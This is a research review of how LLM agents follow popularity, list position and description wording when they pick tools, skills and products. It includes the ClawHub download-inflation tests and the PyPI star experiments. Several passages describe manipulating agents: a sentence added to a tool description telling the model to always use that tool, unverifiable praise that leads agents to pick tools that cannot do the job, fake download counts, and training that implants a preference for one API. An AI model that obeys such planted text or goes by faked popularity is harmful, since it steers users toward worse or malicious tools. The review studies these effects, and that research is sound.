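Zhong, Fang and colleagues (2025), in *Spiral of Silence in Large Language Model Agents*, had 100 agents rate a film one after another. Each could see the average of the earlier ratings. According to Hashemi and colleagues' summary, this average anchored later ratings, and majority opinion came to dominate when the agents had personas.

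*Do LLM-Driven Agents Exhibit Engagement Mechanisms?* (Peng, Tian and colleagues, 2026) simulated a day on a site like the Chinese microblog Weibo, with 558 agents that all ran on one small Qwen model. On each turn, an agent saw about 7 to 33 posts with running totals of likes and reshares, and could read, like, repost or quote them. When agents saw the fewest posts and had no guidance about what users normally do, each one-unit rise in the logarithm of a post's earlier engagement multiplied the odds of a response by about 102.

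That figure probably overstates the influence of the counts. They arose during the simulation and were not randomly assigned, so a post that appealed to early agents might have appealed to later ones anyway. Separating the two effects would require a test with false counts.

The researchers varied the number of posts shown and whether the prompt described reposting as the usual response. Without that description, showing about 33 posts instead of 7 reduced the multiplier from 102 to about 45. With it, the same change raised the multiplier from about 170 to nearly 3,000, though from a very low base, since agents in the longest-list condition responded only about 2% of the time. Salganik and colleagues had predicted that a longer list would strengthen social influence, but in this simulation it did so only when the prompt described reposting as usual.

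Votes can also influence agents in only one direction. In *OASIS* (2024), researchers simulated a Reddit-style forum and gave some false posts initial likes and others initial dislikes. With 100 agents, the votes made no difference. With 10,000, agents disagreed more with posts that had started with dislikes, which was the correct response because the posts were false. Initial likes still had no clear effect.

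### A trading experiment with less herding

In *Financial Stability Implications of Generative AI*, Hansen and Lee (2025) repeated an experiment that Cipriani and Guarino had run with 32 finance professionals in London. The traders deal in an asset worth either 0 or 100, with equal probability. Each trader has a private signal about the asset's value that is right 70% of the time, and can see the price and all earlier trades. In each of eight rounds, a computer selects one trader, who can buy, sell or do nothing. A buyer earns the asset's value minus the price, and a seller earns the price minus the value.

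Before each selection, all traders state what they would do after a good signal and after a bad one. A trader who would buy in both cases, or sell in both cases, is ignoring the signal. This is herding if the trade follows the majority of earlier trades and contrarian trading if it goes against that majority.

Hansen and Lee used Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Llama 3 70B and Amazon's Nova Pro. They tested three rules for how the price responds to trades. If the price adjusts fully, it already reflects what earlier traders knew, so a trader always does best by following their own signal. If it adjusts slowly or not at all, a trader can sometimes do better by following the others.

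| Share of decisions | Price adjusts fully | Price adjusts slowly | Price never changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agents that bought on a good signal and sold on a bad one | 61% | 97% | over 99% |
| Professionals who did so | 46% | 51% | not tested |
| Agents that made the same trade on either signal | 9% | 0% | 0% |
| Professionals who did so | 19% | 12% | not tested |
| Agents' decisions in which herding was optimal | 0% | 37% | 38% |

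The agents never herded under any of the rules. When they made the same trade on either signal, they always went against the majority.

The agents avoided herding largely because they ignored the other traders. In nearly two thirds of their written explanations, they estimated the asset's value from their own signal alone, as 70 after a good signal and 30 after a bad one. In one session, four sales in a row helped push the price down to 15.52. An agent with a bad signal still chose to buy, because its estimate of 30 was above the price. It ignored the earlier sales, which suggested that the asset was worthless.

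The same mistake explains why agents almost always followed their own signals when the price stayed near 50. They treated a value of 70 as a reason to buy and a value of 30 as a reason to sell, whatever the others had done, so they missed every opportunity to profit from herding. Llama 3 mentioned market trends more often than the other models, but it also followed its own signal in about 98% of decisions or more.

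Changing the prompt was enough to produce herding. After Hansen and Lee told the agents when herding was optimal, the agents herded in 47% of decisions under the slow price rule. Their average expected payoff rose from 3.8 to 15 units of the experiment's currency. An instruction to prefer popular tools, such as the one in *find-skills*, might similarly override a model's tendency to rely on its own information.

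The agents resisted herding, but their reasoning was not always reliable. When red stood for the good signal and green for the bad one, Claude 3.5 Sonnet traded the wrong way in every decision, and Llama 3 sometimes herded. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Hansen and Lee ran in extended reasoning mode, behaved much as before.

Other financial experiments have had mixed results. *AI Agent Observability in Finance* (2026), a survey of trading agents, contrasts Hansen and Lee's result with a study in which models copied analysts' ratings from their prompts. *Dissecting AI Trading* (2026) reports that agents reproduced patterns known from human investors, while *Machine Spirits* (2026) reports wide differences between models in a market with six agents. *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability, From Model Risk to Systemic Risk* (2026) says that no experiment has yet tested whether agents herd more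 in a crisis.

### What determines whether agents follow

| Experiment | What agents could judge by, besides others' choices | Right answer? | Payoff? | Did agents follow others? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Songs | Titles and the lyrics of four songs | No | No | Yes, but reasoning models less |
| Meaningless options | Nothing | No | No | Yes, especially stronger models |
| Opinion pairs | The model's own leaning | No | No | Yes, unless the leaning was strong |
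| Simulated microblog | The text of the posts | No | No | Probably |
| Trading | A signal that was right 70% of the time | Yes | Yes | No, unless instructed |

The trading task had a private signal, a right answer and a payoff, so the comparison alone can't show which of these prevented herding. The payoff is the least likely explanation, because Hansen and Lee made the currency worthless in one variation and worth a million pounds per unit in another, and the agents traded much as before. Having a right answer isn't enough to prevent herding, since models can abandon facts they had recalled correctly when their peers unanimously give a wrong answer. The private signal probably mattered most, because the prompt stated its accuracy and the agents could turn it into a price with simple arithmetic. Tool descriptions seldom provide a comparable signal.

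An agent's uncertainty matters for the same reason. Hashemi and colleagues cite *Conformity in Large Language Models* (Zhu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), which found that a model's uncertainty predicted whether it would conform to a unanimous group. In the opinion experiment, too, groups were most likely to get stuck when the model had only a weak leaning.

The size of the majority also matters, but less when a question has a factual answer. *Herd Behavior* (2025) reports that models shown how many peers agreed and disagreed with them changed their answers on 22% of factual questions and 27% of opinion questions. The best predictor of a change was the number of agreeing peers minus the number of disagreeing peers, which had a correlation with changing an answer of −0.47 for opinion questions and −0.23 for factual ones. Majorities in a registry can be far larger than in these tests, since a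 skill with 100,000 installs may appear beside one with 100.

Agents that can work out the answer themselves, for instance by testing a tool, should be harder to mislead. But they may also neglect useful evidence from others, as the trading agents did after doing their own calculation. An agent that keeps the first tool to pass its test could likewise miss a good reason why most others chose a different one.

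## Laboratory tests of how agents choose among tools

Researchers have also tested how agents choose among real tools and among products in a simulated shop. These experiments resemble a tool registry more closely than experiments with songs do, but each gives the agent a fixed list, so no agent's choice changes what a later agent sees. They measure how one agent responds to a tool's description, popularity and place in the list, which is only one step of a feedback loop.

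### Five APIs for the same job

*BiasBusters* (Blankenstein, Yu and colleagues, 2025), a project of the University of Oxford and Microsoft, sorted real APIs from the online marketplace RapidAPI into ten groups of five. The five APIs in each group did the same job, such as forecasting the weather or identifying the language of a text. For each group, the researchers generated 100 requests that any of the five APIs could fulfil.

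Each model read a request and the five descriptions, reasoned briefly in writing, and called at most one API. It handled every request five times, with the list rotated so that each API stood in each position once. If Pᵢ is the share of choices that went to API i, and there are K APIs, the bias is

δ = ½ Σᵢ |Pᵢ − 1/K|

The bias is the fraction of choices that would have to move to produce an even split. For example, shares of 50%, 20%, 10%, 10% and 10% give a bias of 0.3. The researchers applied the same formula to the five list positions and averaged the two results.

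| Model | API bias | Position bias | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 235B | 0.330 | 0.168 | 0.249 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 0.320 | 0.336 | 0.328 |
| ToolLLaMA | 0.277 | 0.391 | 0.334 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.365 | 0.306 | 0.335 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.370 | 0.325 | 0.347 |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 0.331 | 0.423 | 0.377 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp | 0.249 | 0.504 | 0.377 |

The averages of 0.25 to 0.38 are high, because even a completely rigid model would average only 0.4. A model that always called the same API, wherever it was listed, would have an API bias of 0.8 and a position bias of 0, for an average of 0.4. A model that always called the top entry would also average 0.4. Six of the seven models were therefore not far from being completely rigid.

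The models date from 2023 to 2025. Five of them, each from a different company (GPT-4.1 mini, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Gemini 2.5 Flash, DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp and Qwen3 235B), favoured largely the same APIs. The two oldest, GPT-3.5 Turbo and ToolLLaMA, had more distinct preferences. Models from different developers can thus share a prior, as they did in the opinion experiment.

The best predictor of how often models chose an API was how closely its description matched the wording of the request, but the seven features measured explained less than 40% of the variation. Replacing the description of a group's most popular API with random text shifted 42% of Gemini's choices on average. Changing names had a smaller and less consistent effect. Some bias remained even after the researchers scrambled names, descriptions and parameters together, so the models also relied on cues that the researchers could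 not identify.

Training can create such a preference. Blankenstein and colleagues continued training a small model, Qwen3-8B, on about 3.5 million tokens filled with one API's description and other details. The model then chose that API 12.8% of the time within its group, up from 0.6%. If popular tools also appear more often in the text that companies use to train new models, popularity could reinforce itself from one generation of models to the next, even on registries that display no counts.

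### Praise in a description

Because agents rely on descriptions, publishers can attract them by rewriting the text. Wang (2026), in *Advertising to Agents*, showed agents two listings for the same kind of tool and required them to call one. The main tests used two small OpenAI models, GPT-5.4 nano and GPT-5.4 mini, and presented every pair in both orders. Wang added up to four kinds of praise to one listing: a superlative, a claim of popularity, an endorsement by unnamed experts and a promise of good results. None of the praise included checkable facts.

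When all four kinds were used together, the share of agents choosing the praised tool rose from 53% to 96% for nano and from 47% to 90% for mini, a gain of about 43 percentage points for each. On tasks that Wang held back until the analysis was final, the gains were 35 points for nano and 31 for mini. A checkable specification, such as the resolution of a weather forecast, raised the share by 28 points for nano and 40 for mini, about as much as a single superlative did.

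Praise also drew agents to tools that could not do the job. When a tool's numerical limit was too low for the request, praise raised the rate at which nano chose it from 16% to 51%, and the rate for mini from 0% to 21%. In one task, the agent had to handle a 300 MB file and could choose between a tool with a 5 MB limit and one with a 2 GB limit. Nano chose the 5 MB tool in half of the trials without praise and in 80% with it. Neither model ever chose a tool that covered the wrong region or language. Wang separated numerical limits from limits on region and language only after seeing the data, so this result is less certain than the main one. It still suggests how a worse tool could climb a ranking based on installs.

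An instruction in a tool's description can have an even stronger effect. In *Gaming Tool Preferences in Agentic LLMs*, Faghih, Wang and colleagues (2025) gave models two copies of the same tool. To one description they added a sentence that called the tool the most effective for its purpose and told the model to use it whenever possible. GPT-4.1 then used the edited copy correctly in 78.3% of cases and the original in 10.5%. For o4-mini, a reasoning model, the figures were 87.2% and 0% on a larger set of cases. Reasoning models herded less on songs, but o4-mini was the most susceptible of ten models to the added sentence.

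### Install counts, stars and reviews

Some registries show stars rather than downloads. *Beyond Maliciousness* (2026) reports that the skill marketplace skillsmp does this. None of the experiments described here showed an agent two tools side by side with different install counts, but several ran similar tests.

Faghih and colleagues added a popularity claim to one of two identical tools. When the claim was "Trusted by over 100,000 users worldwide", GPT-4.1 used that tool correctly in 57.9% of cases and the other in 45.0%. These figures can add up to more than 100% because the model sometimes called both tools. When the claim was "Over 10,000 Github stars", the figures were 57.0% and 51.2%. Claiming 1,000 stars worked about as well as claiming 100,000. Qwen2.5-7B barely responded to any of these claims.

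In Wang's tests, describing a tool as popular among agent developers, without giving a number, made nano pick it 18 points more often and mini 16 points more often. The effect was not statistically significant on held-out tasks. Claude Sonnet 4.6 barely responded to such a phrase in a smaller exploratory test.

In a newer experiment, *A Cue's Hidden Price*, Buecheler, Berbeglia and Guo (2026) measured how large a price increase a popularity claim could offset. They showed shopping agents two matched products, one of which carried a claim, and raised that product's price until agents chose it only half the time. For headphones and the model GPT-4o, a claim of 1,000 customers offset a price increase of 1.3%, a claim of 10,000 offset 12.9%, and a claim of 100,000 offset 21.4%. The wording also became stronger, from "chosen by" to "best-selling" to "#1 best-selling", so the larger customer counts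 may not fully explain the larger effects.

At equal prices, GPT-4o chose the headphones with 10,000 customers in all 144 trials. It also chose headphones with an extra neutral sentence in nearly all trials, although that sentence offset a price increase of only 2%. A trivial cue can thus determine almost every choice between otherwise identical options. An install count could therefore determine which of several interchangeable email tools agents choose, but matter little once one of them is visibly better.

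The most useful figures for predicting a feedback loop come from ACES, a simulated shop. In *What Is Your AI Agent Buying?*, Allouah, Besbes and colleagues (2025) showed agents eight products in two rows of four. They randomly varied each product's position, price, rating, number of reviews and badges, then estimated how much each factor affected the choice. They tested three models from 2025. The table applies their estimates to a product that agents would otherwise choose 10% of the time.

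| Change to the product | Claude Sonnet 4 | GPT-4.1 | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| Twice as many reviews | 12.9% | 15.6% | 13.6% |
| Rating higher by 0.1 stars | 15.4% | 20.3% | 16.0% |
| Move from the bottom row to the top | 27.4% | 24.0% | 13.5% |
| "Overall Pick" badge | 24.3% | 19.9% | 42.6% |
| "Sponsored" badge | 8.9% | 8.0% | 7.9% |

A slightly better rating influenced agents' choices more than twice as many reviews did, which suggests that agents would give considerable weight to a performance score if a registry displayed one. The shop's endorsement also had a large effect, so a registry that gave a similar badge to its most-installed tool would considerably strengthen the feedback by which installs lead to more installs.

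The three models had different favourites. Claude Sonnet 4 chose one Fitbit watch 45% of the time, while GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash chose it about 25%. The agreement Blankenstein and colleagues found across companies therefore does not always hold. It may be weaker for consumer products, where the request leaves more room for taste.

The review estimates also give a value for r, the strength of feedback in the mathematical models. In the ACES analysis, other things being equal, an agent chooses a product with n reviews with probability proportional to e^(β ln n) = n^β, so β plays the role of r. The estimates of β are 0.42 for Claude Sonnet 4, 0.74 for GPT-4.1 and 0.50 for Gemini 2.5 Flash.

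All three values of r are below 1, so if agents responded to install counts in the same way, counts alone would not lock in one of two equal tools. A chance lead could still last a long time, because at r = 0.74 the total number of choices must grow about 14-fold to halve it.

These values may be too low for a new registry, because agents in the shop could also consult prices and ratings, and the researchers varied existing review counts rather than starting from zero. In the song experiment, where agents had less information, showing counts with the songs in random order was enough to make outcomes differ widely between worlds.

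### The conflict over position bias

Most tests with tools found a strong position bias. When Wang's two listings were identical, nano and mini each picked the first about 86% of the time. Faghih and colleagues found that GPT-4.1 correctly used the first of two identical tools in 80.2% of cases and the second in 13.6%. Qwen2.5-7B never used the second tool correctly.

The position an agent favours depends on its model. In Wang's exploratory tests, Claude Sonnet 4.6 chose the second of two neutral listings 79% of the time. In ACES, all three models favoured the top row, but GPT-4.1 preferred the first column, Claude Sonnet 4 the two middle ones, and Gemini 2.5 Flash the third and fourth. When Allouah and colleagues replaced the web page with a plain ranked list in text, Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT-4.1 favoured the first entry most, and Gemini the third. An update to Gemini 2.5 Flash reversed its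 preference from the bottom row to the top, so a single update can change the bias of every agent using a model at once.

The song experiment by Hashemi and colleagues seems to contradict all this, because most of its models showed little position bias.

Differences between models can't explain the conflict, because two models were tested with both songs and tools. GPT-4o chose almost evenly among song positions, but it picked the first of two neutral tool listings in all of Wang's exploratory trials. Claude Sonnet 4.6 also showed little position bias with songs, but it strongly preferred the second tool.

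Randomness in the models' output, which temperature controls, is a more plausible explanation and may contribute, but it is unlikely to be the main cause. Wang's main tests used temperature 0, at which a model with a slight preference for the first listing will choose it every time. The non-reasoning models in the song experiment ran at 1.0, where the same preference would make only a small difference to their choices. But Buecheler and colleagues used a temperature of 0.7 and still found that every model nearly always chose the first of two identical products at the same price.

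A better explanation is that agents use position to break ties. Song titles differ, and each agent had a persona with favourite genres, so it had some reason to prefer one title to another, which it would not have with two identical tools. Nano's bias in Wang's tests followed this pattern closely. The gap between first and second place was 72 points for identical listings, 47 for equivalent listings in different words, and 0 when only one tool covered the region or language the request needed.

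Other tests also suggest that position matters more when the options are hard to tell apart. In BiasBusters, position bias tended to be high in groups of APIs with no clear favourite and low in groups with one. Buecheler and colleagues found that agents chose the first product 56% of the time overall, but about 65% when the listings contained little to distinguish the products. For price-sensitive models, a price difference of 3.2% or less was enough to cancel the advantage of first place.

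Tie-breaking doesn't explain all of these results. Mini's gap was 78 points for equivalent listings, slightly larger than for identical ones. When the praised tool had a numerical limit that was too low, nano strongly favoured whichever tool came second, for no obvious reason. Position also affected choices in ACES, even though the products had different prices and ratings. But those agents knew nothing about the buyer's tastes, so several products may have seemed about equally good.

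The number of picks may also matter. Agents choosing songs picked four titles, while agents in the other tests picked one option, so even a weak preference was enough to decide their choice. List length may matter as well. This is untested, though Blankenstein and colleagues found that the number of tools shown mattered less than which tools they were. An experiment with 48 nearly identical tools, or with song titles shown two at a time, could separate these explanations.

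The tests with tools are probably the better guide for registries with many near-duplicates, such as the 169 tools named "send_email". But an agent searching for an unusual tool may find only one that fits and choose it wherever it appears. Hashemi and colleagues add that even a small position bias could steer a whole population of agents towards whatever reached the top early.

### From a single choice to a feedback loop

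None of these experiments let agents' choices reorder the list, but arithmetic shows what could happen if they had. Suppose a registry sorts two identical tools by install count, hides the counts, and lists tied tools in random order. Both tools start with zero installs, and each agent installs the top one with probability 0.86, as in Wang's tests with identical listings.

The first agent's choice puts one tool ahead by a single install. After that, each agent extends the lead by one with probability 0.86 or reduces it by one with probability 0.14. Let x be the probability that a lead of one ever disappears. Either the next agent removes it at once, or the lead grows to two and must then shrink by one twice, so

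x = 0.14 + 0.86x²

The relevant solution is x = 0.14 / 0.86, or about 0.16, so the tool that gets the first install has about an 84% chance of never being caught. If the other tool does catch up, the race starts again from a tie, and this repeats until one tool leads for good.

The permanent leader ends with about 86% of installs in every world, but either tool is equally likely to become the leader. Two worlds have different leaders half the time, so a tool's share differs between them by 36 points on average. That difference is slightly larger than in the basic urn model, even though no agent here sees a count. If the registry instead listed tied tools alphabetically, the first one listed would become the permanent leader in 86% of worlds.

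The calculation assumes that each agent independently has the same chance of choosing the top tool. But Wang's 86% is an average over different tasks and wordings at temperature 0. Agents given identical requests might all behave the same way, and the first choice could then determine all the later ones.

A preference for the second position has the opposite effect. If agents chose the top tool only 21% of the time, as Claude Sonnet 4.6 did, most of them would install the tool that was behind. The lead would exceed three installs only about 1% of the time, and each tool would end with half the market. In an even mixture of these agents and agents like nano, the top tool would get 53.5% of choices, and one tool would eventually lead permanently by a small margin.

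Praise in a tool's description can also outweigh an early lead. When Wang's praised tool was listed second, nano still chose it 98% of the time and mini 82%. On a list sorted by installs, a plainly described tool that led by chance would soon fall behind the praised tool, which would win in nearly every world. The winner would be predictable, but it would win because of advertising. If both publishers added the same praise, chance would probably decide the winner again.

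Visible counts and sorting can reinforce each other. For example, the ACES shop could show two equal products, one above the other, and always put the one with more reviews in the top row. If the top row multiplies a product's odds of being chosen over the other by V, and agents respond to reviews with strength r, the ratio of the leader's sales to the follower's settles at V^(1/(1 − r)). This assumes that each sale adds one review and that the estimates of V and r hold for any number of reviews.

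| Leader's long-run share of sales | Claude Sonnet 4 | GPT-4.1 | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| Counts visible, order random | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| Counts hidden, sorted by popularity | 77% | 74% | 59% |
| Counts visible, sorted by popularity | 89% | 98% | 67% |

If the shop displayed review counts and sorted by popularity, 98% of GPT-4.1 agents' purchases would go to whichever of the two equal products took the lead by chance.

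## Field tests of false popularity in software registries

If visible counts influence which tool an agent picks, inflating a tool's count should bring it real users. Field tests of this have had mixed results. In 2023, two researchers gave Python packages extra stars and downloads and found no effect on later downloads. In early 2026, security researchers inflated the download counts of test skills on ClawHub, and strangers soon ran them. These results conflict less than they seem to, because the 2023 experiments could have missed a moderate effect and the ClawHub tests had no control group.

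### Stars and downloads for Python packages

Shen and Sood (2026) describe both 2023 experiments in *Social Proof is in the Pudding*. They studied packages, which are ready-made pieces of code that developers install from the Python Package Index (PyPI). Many packages also have a page on GitHub, a code-sharing site where users can give a project a star.

For the first experiment, Shen and Sood found 622 packages that had appeared on PyPI in the last week of April 2023 and had a public GitHub page. They chose new packages because their quality is the hardest to judge, which should make popularity matter most. They picked 100 at random and had people they knew give each one about 20 stars. Of these 100, 25 also received 50 stars bought from a vendor. By 21 May, the median package had 69 stars in the group with bought stars, 20 in the group without them and none in the control group.

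The main outcome was the number of downloads from PyPI, excluding known bots. Shen and Sood compared medians because a few packages distorted the averages. One package in the larger-dose group passed 500,000 downloads, probably because Google had announced support for it two days before the stars began to arrive. The table shows how far each group's median was above the control group's, with 95% confidence intervals.

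| Date in 2023 | Control group's median downloads | Smaller dose (75 packages) | Larger dose (25 packages) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 21 June | 84 | +8 (−26 to +42) | +14 (−86 to +114) |
| 21 July | 98 | +25 (−23 to +73) | +24 (−74 to +122) |
| 21 August | 119 | +28 (−28 to +84) | +7 (−93 to +107) |

None of the differences is statistically significant, and the stars had no detectable effect on other activity, such as bug reports and proposed code changes. But the intervals are wide. Based on the August figures, the smaller dose of stars could have cut downloads by a quarter or raised them by 70%, and the larger dose could have nearly doubled them. The experiment therefore makes a dramatic effect unlikely, but it can't rule out an advantage large enough to start a feedback loop.

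In the second, much larger experiment, Shen and Sood took 23,916 PyPI packages, chose 4,814 at random, and downloaded each of those 100 times in early June 2023. This raised the median count from about 20 to about 100. Over the next six weeks, the gap between the two groups shrank by about 0.2 downloads a day. It would have kept growing if the higher count had attracted developers.

This experiment could have detected a change of just over one download in the median, or about 2% of the overall median of 49. The paper gives 0.4%, apparently because it uses 23,900, the number of packages, as the median. Average downloads depend heavily on a few hugely popular packages, and the experiment could reliably detect only a change of about 83% or more in that average.

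However, few developers would have seen the false counts. PyPI does not display download statistics, according to the Python Packaging User Guide's *Analyzing PyPI package downloads*. Stufft's *PyPI Download Counts* announced their removal from the site's pages in 2013, partly because a high count doesn't mean a project is good. Developers can still look up the figures in a public dataset. The second experiment was therefore very precise, but it measured the effect of a mostly hidden signal. The first used a visible signal but included too few packages.

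Shen and Sood kept both doses small for ethical reasons, since they were changing figures on live sites without the consent of the packages' makers. They warn that commercial campaigns use larger numbers and sustain them for longer. They also note that the results come from obscure packages in one programming language, in 2023. Few agents were choosing packages then, and the researchers think false popularity may work better when agents install software with little human oversight.

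They suggest that developers pay little attention to stars because anyone can buy stars cheaply, and because developers have a reason to check a package that could break their own software. This explanation fits an earlier experiment they cite, in which false upvotes on a news site raised later ratings for some topics but not for posts about information technology. However, van de Rijt and colleagues had found that small early endorsements made later success more likely on other sites, including Kickstarter and Wikipedia.

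Data on real campaigns suggest that fake stars have a small effect that fades. *Six Million (Suspected) Fake Stars on GitHub* (He, Kapravelos and colleagues, 2024) identifies 18,617 projects with suspected fake-star campaigns in GitHub's records from July 2019 to December 2024. When a project gained 1% more fake stars in one month, it typically gained 0.07% more real stars in the next month and 0.03% more in the month after. When it gained 1% more real stars instead, the later gains were about five times as large, at 0.36% and 0.15%. In later months, projects with more fake stars gained slightly fewer real ones.

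The false leads in MusicLab's inverted ranking also shrank over time. But He and colleagues caution that their figures may not reflect cause and effect. For example, an inexperienced owner may be more likely to buy stars and also more likely to run a project that people lose interest in. The figures also measure stars, and many users star projects they never install.

### False download counts on ClawHub

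ClawHub is the public registry for OpenClaw, an agent that runs on a user's own computer and takes requests through messaging apps such as Telegram. Anyone can publish a skill there, subject to automated checks. Each listing shows the skill's owner, versions, files, security scan results, downloads, installs and stars, according to OpenClaw's *How ClawHub Works*. Users can browse the site or have an agent search it. In *After the Party*, Xiong and Zhang (2026) counted 65,175 skills on 22 June 2026, almost twice as many as in March. The median skill had 515 downloads.

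Jamieson O'Reilly, founder of the security firm Dvuln, ran the first test around the end of January 2026. He published a skill called "What Would Elon Do", which offered to help people make decisions like Elon Musk, and told The Stack that he had raised its download count to over 4,000. The skill rose to the top of the download chart. By O'Reilly's count, 16 developers in seven countries downloaded it in eight hours, before he ended the test. When they used it, it displayed a harmless message saying that they had been hacked, according to 404 Media's *Silicon Valley’s Favorite New AI Agent Has Serious Security Flaws*. O'Reilly attributed the downloads to users who "assume popularity equals safety".

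*Hijacking trust*, by the security software company Silverfort, describes a larger test. Silverfort published a skill for managing Outlook email and calendars and requested more than 20,000 false downloads of it, and the skill reached first place in its category. Over six days, the company recorded about 3,900 executions of the skill in more than 50 cities, including some at public companies. It reported the underlying flaw on 16 March 2026, and OpenClaw's developers fixed it within a day.

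Silverfort also asked an OpenClaw agent to find a skill for email and calendar tasks. The agent searched ClawHub, picked the test skill and explained that it had the highest score.

Neither test had a control group, so nobody knows how many people would have used the same skill with an honest count. Some probably would have. In *Under the Hood of SKILL.md*, Saha, Faghih and Feizi (2026) tracked the 50 newest skills on ClawHub. Their results imply that many gained downloads within an hour.

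The 3,900 executions could also have come from far fewer installations. For example, one agent in each of 50 cities, running the skill 13 times a day, would produce that number in six days. Silverfort also did not separate the installations that agents chose from those that people chose. Its one query to an agent is only anecdotal evidence, because agents can answer differently when someone repeats or rewords a question.

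Silverfort recommends its own security plugin as a remedy, and O'Reilly also works in security. Both had more reason to publish a striking result than a failed test. Neither reported whether the real downloads attracted more downloads, so their tests may show a response to a false count but not a feedback loop.

Attackers seem to believe that false counts work. *Towards Secure Agent Skills* (2026) describes campaigns in which automated accounts downloaded harmful skills in bulk and gave them good reviews, and it reports that one such skill reached first place in its category. Without a comparison, though, we can't tell how many installations the false popularity caused.

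### Why the results differ

The size of the increase in downloads is one possible explanation. Silverfort's 20,000 downloads were about 39 times the median skill's total in June, while Shen and Sood raised the median count on PyPI about fivefold. But a fivefold increase should have had a visible effect if developers had seen it. In the simulated shop, Claude Sonnet 4's odds of choosing a product rose in proportion to its review count raised to the power 0.42. If developers responded to downloads in the same way, a fivefold increase would roughly double a package's odds of being chosen (5^0.42 ≈ 2). The PyPI experiment could easily have detected an effect of that size.

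A better explanation is that the false counts on ClawHub made the skills easier to find. Shen and Sood kept the number of extra stars too low to put a package on GitHub's trending list, so most developers would have seen the stars only after finding the package some other way. ClawHub let users sort skills by popularity, and O'Reilly said the site encouraged this. A high count could therefore help users find a skill as well as make them more likely to install it. This fits Krumme and colleagues' finding that MusicLab's counts mainly affected which songs people tried.

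In ClawHub's search results, however, the count had much less influence. *SDO*, a blog post based on the site's source code in March 2026, gives the formula for a skill's score as

score = similarity + name match + 0.08 × ln(1 + downloads)

Similarity runs from 0 to about 1 and measures how close the skill's text is in meaning to the search query. A match between the query and the skill's name can add up to 2.5 points. The formula gives these values for downloads:

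| Downloads | Points added to the score |
|---|---|
| 10 | 0.19 |
| 100 | 0.37 |
| 515 (the median skill in June 2026) | 0.50 |
| 4,000 (O'Reilly's false count) | 0.66 |
| 20,000 (Silverfort's false count) | 0.79 |

The first 100 downloads add as much to a skill's score as the next 9,900. Silverfort's false download count put its skill only 0.29 points ahead of a median skill, less than half of what a partial match with the skill's name could add. The skill's name and description may have contributed more to its high score than the false downloads did, although the company credited the downloads. The agent might have picked the same skill without the false downloads.

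According to Silverfort, the agent chooses a skill based on its name, summary and score. It can therefore favour popular skills without knowing their download counts, by relying on a score that includes popularity. This feedback would be weak, because doubling a skill's downloads adds only about 0.06 points to its score. It would matter mainly among skills that match a query almost equally well, such as near-copies of one another. But on a list that users sort by downloads, a lead of one download is enough to put a skill first.

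These tests provide almost no evidence for another possible explanation, that agents are easier to mislead than developers. O'Reilly says the people who downloaded his skill were developers. Silverfort's executions show that OpenClaw agents ran its skill, but a person may have chosen it for them. Only the single query shows an agent making the choice.

The remaining explanation is that quality is harder to check on ClawHub. Xiong and Zhang found that 78% of its skills had neither a star nor a comment. The site's three automated scanners disagreed on 38% of the skills that all three had checked. Two human reviewers examined a sample of 180 skills, and the best scanner caught only 61% of those they thought needed attention. The reviewers had concerns about 24% of the skills that no scanner had flagged. Unit 42, the research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, found five harmful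 skills that ClawHub had not blocked between February and May 2026.

ClawHub users thus have few reliable signs of quality, so they could depend more on download counts. But the new packages in the GitHub experiment were also hard to judge, and the extra stars had no detectable effect on them. Shen and Sood checked whether stars mattered more for larger packages or those with longer documentation. They found no clear difference, though their estimates were too imprecise to rule one out.

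Visibility is the most likely reason the results differed. Most developers never saw the false counts on PyPI, and the extra stars on GitHub did little to help developers find a package. On ClawHub, users could see the false counts and sort by them.

### A decisive test

A registry could test how much false popularity matters by running a randomised experiment with its users' consent. It would list several harmless skills that do the same job, such as summarising a calendar, and randomly vary the popularity count each account sees for each skill. Shen and Sood could not measure the effect of stars precisely because downloads differed so much between packages. The registry could avoid this problem by comparing accounts that saw different counts for the same skill.

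Some accounts would see the false counts beside skills in random order, to test persuasion alone. Others would see the skills sorted by the false counts with the numbers hidden, to test position alone. A third group would see both the counts and the sorted order, and a control group would see neither. Repeating this with false counts of five and forty times the median would cover the levels of inflation used on PyPI and in Silverfort's test.

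Suppose a skill normally gets 10% of installations. The registry would need about 3,800 accounts in each group for an 80% chance of detecting an increase to 12%, or about 700 in each group for an increase to 15%. These figures assume that accounts choose independently. But agents built on the same model may give nearly identical answers, so the test should include several models and many differently worded requests.

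For each installation, the registry would record whether a person or an agent chose the skill, and which model the agent used. It would count the accounts that installed a skill and those that still used it a month later, because the number of executions doesn't show how many users chose it. One skill should be worse than the others in a harmless, measurable way, such as leaving out one appointment in ten. The results would show whether false popularity can outweigh a difference in quality, and whether users notice and switch.

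Testing for a feedback loop requires separate worlds, as in MusicLab. The registry could divide accounts among 16 worlds, give one skill a false lead in eight of them, and start every skill at zero in the other eight. Real installations would then change the counts and the order within each world. The first eight worlds would show whether a false lead grows or fades, and the others whether chance makes different skills win in different worlds. The test should run well over two months, because the short-term gains that He and colleagues found had turned into losses by then.

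Asking for consent could affect the results, because people who know that some counts are false may trust all of them less. Shen and Sood propose a registry whose users and package makers agree in advance to take part in experiments. They also point out that tests on coding agents avoid the problem, since no uninformed person makes the choice. Researchers could run the agent part of the test on a private copy of a registry without misleading any users.

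## What deployed agents choose and how concentrated it is

In the laboratory tests, researchers decided which tools an agent could see. Data from real use show which tools developers and agents end up with when nobody controls the list. A few options dominate most of these data, but a popularity ranking is only one of several possible causes.

### Downloads of MCP servers

Stein collected 19,388 MCP servers with 177,436 tools from GitHub and the marketplace Smithery. For 3,854 of the servers, Stein also found monthly download counts between November 2024 and February 2026 from the package registries PyPI (for Python) and npm (for JavaScript).

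| Share of downloads | npm | PyPI |
|---|---|---|
| Top 1% of servers (13 on each site) | 79.3% | 42.9% |
| Top 10% of servers | 93.1% | 74.5% |

These shares imply a Gini coefficient of at least 0.90 on npm and 0.68 on PyPI, since any inequality within each group would raise it. The average coefficient was about 0.50 across the worlds of MusicLab's list experiment and 0.79 for the language models that saw a sorted list of songs.

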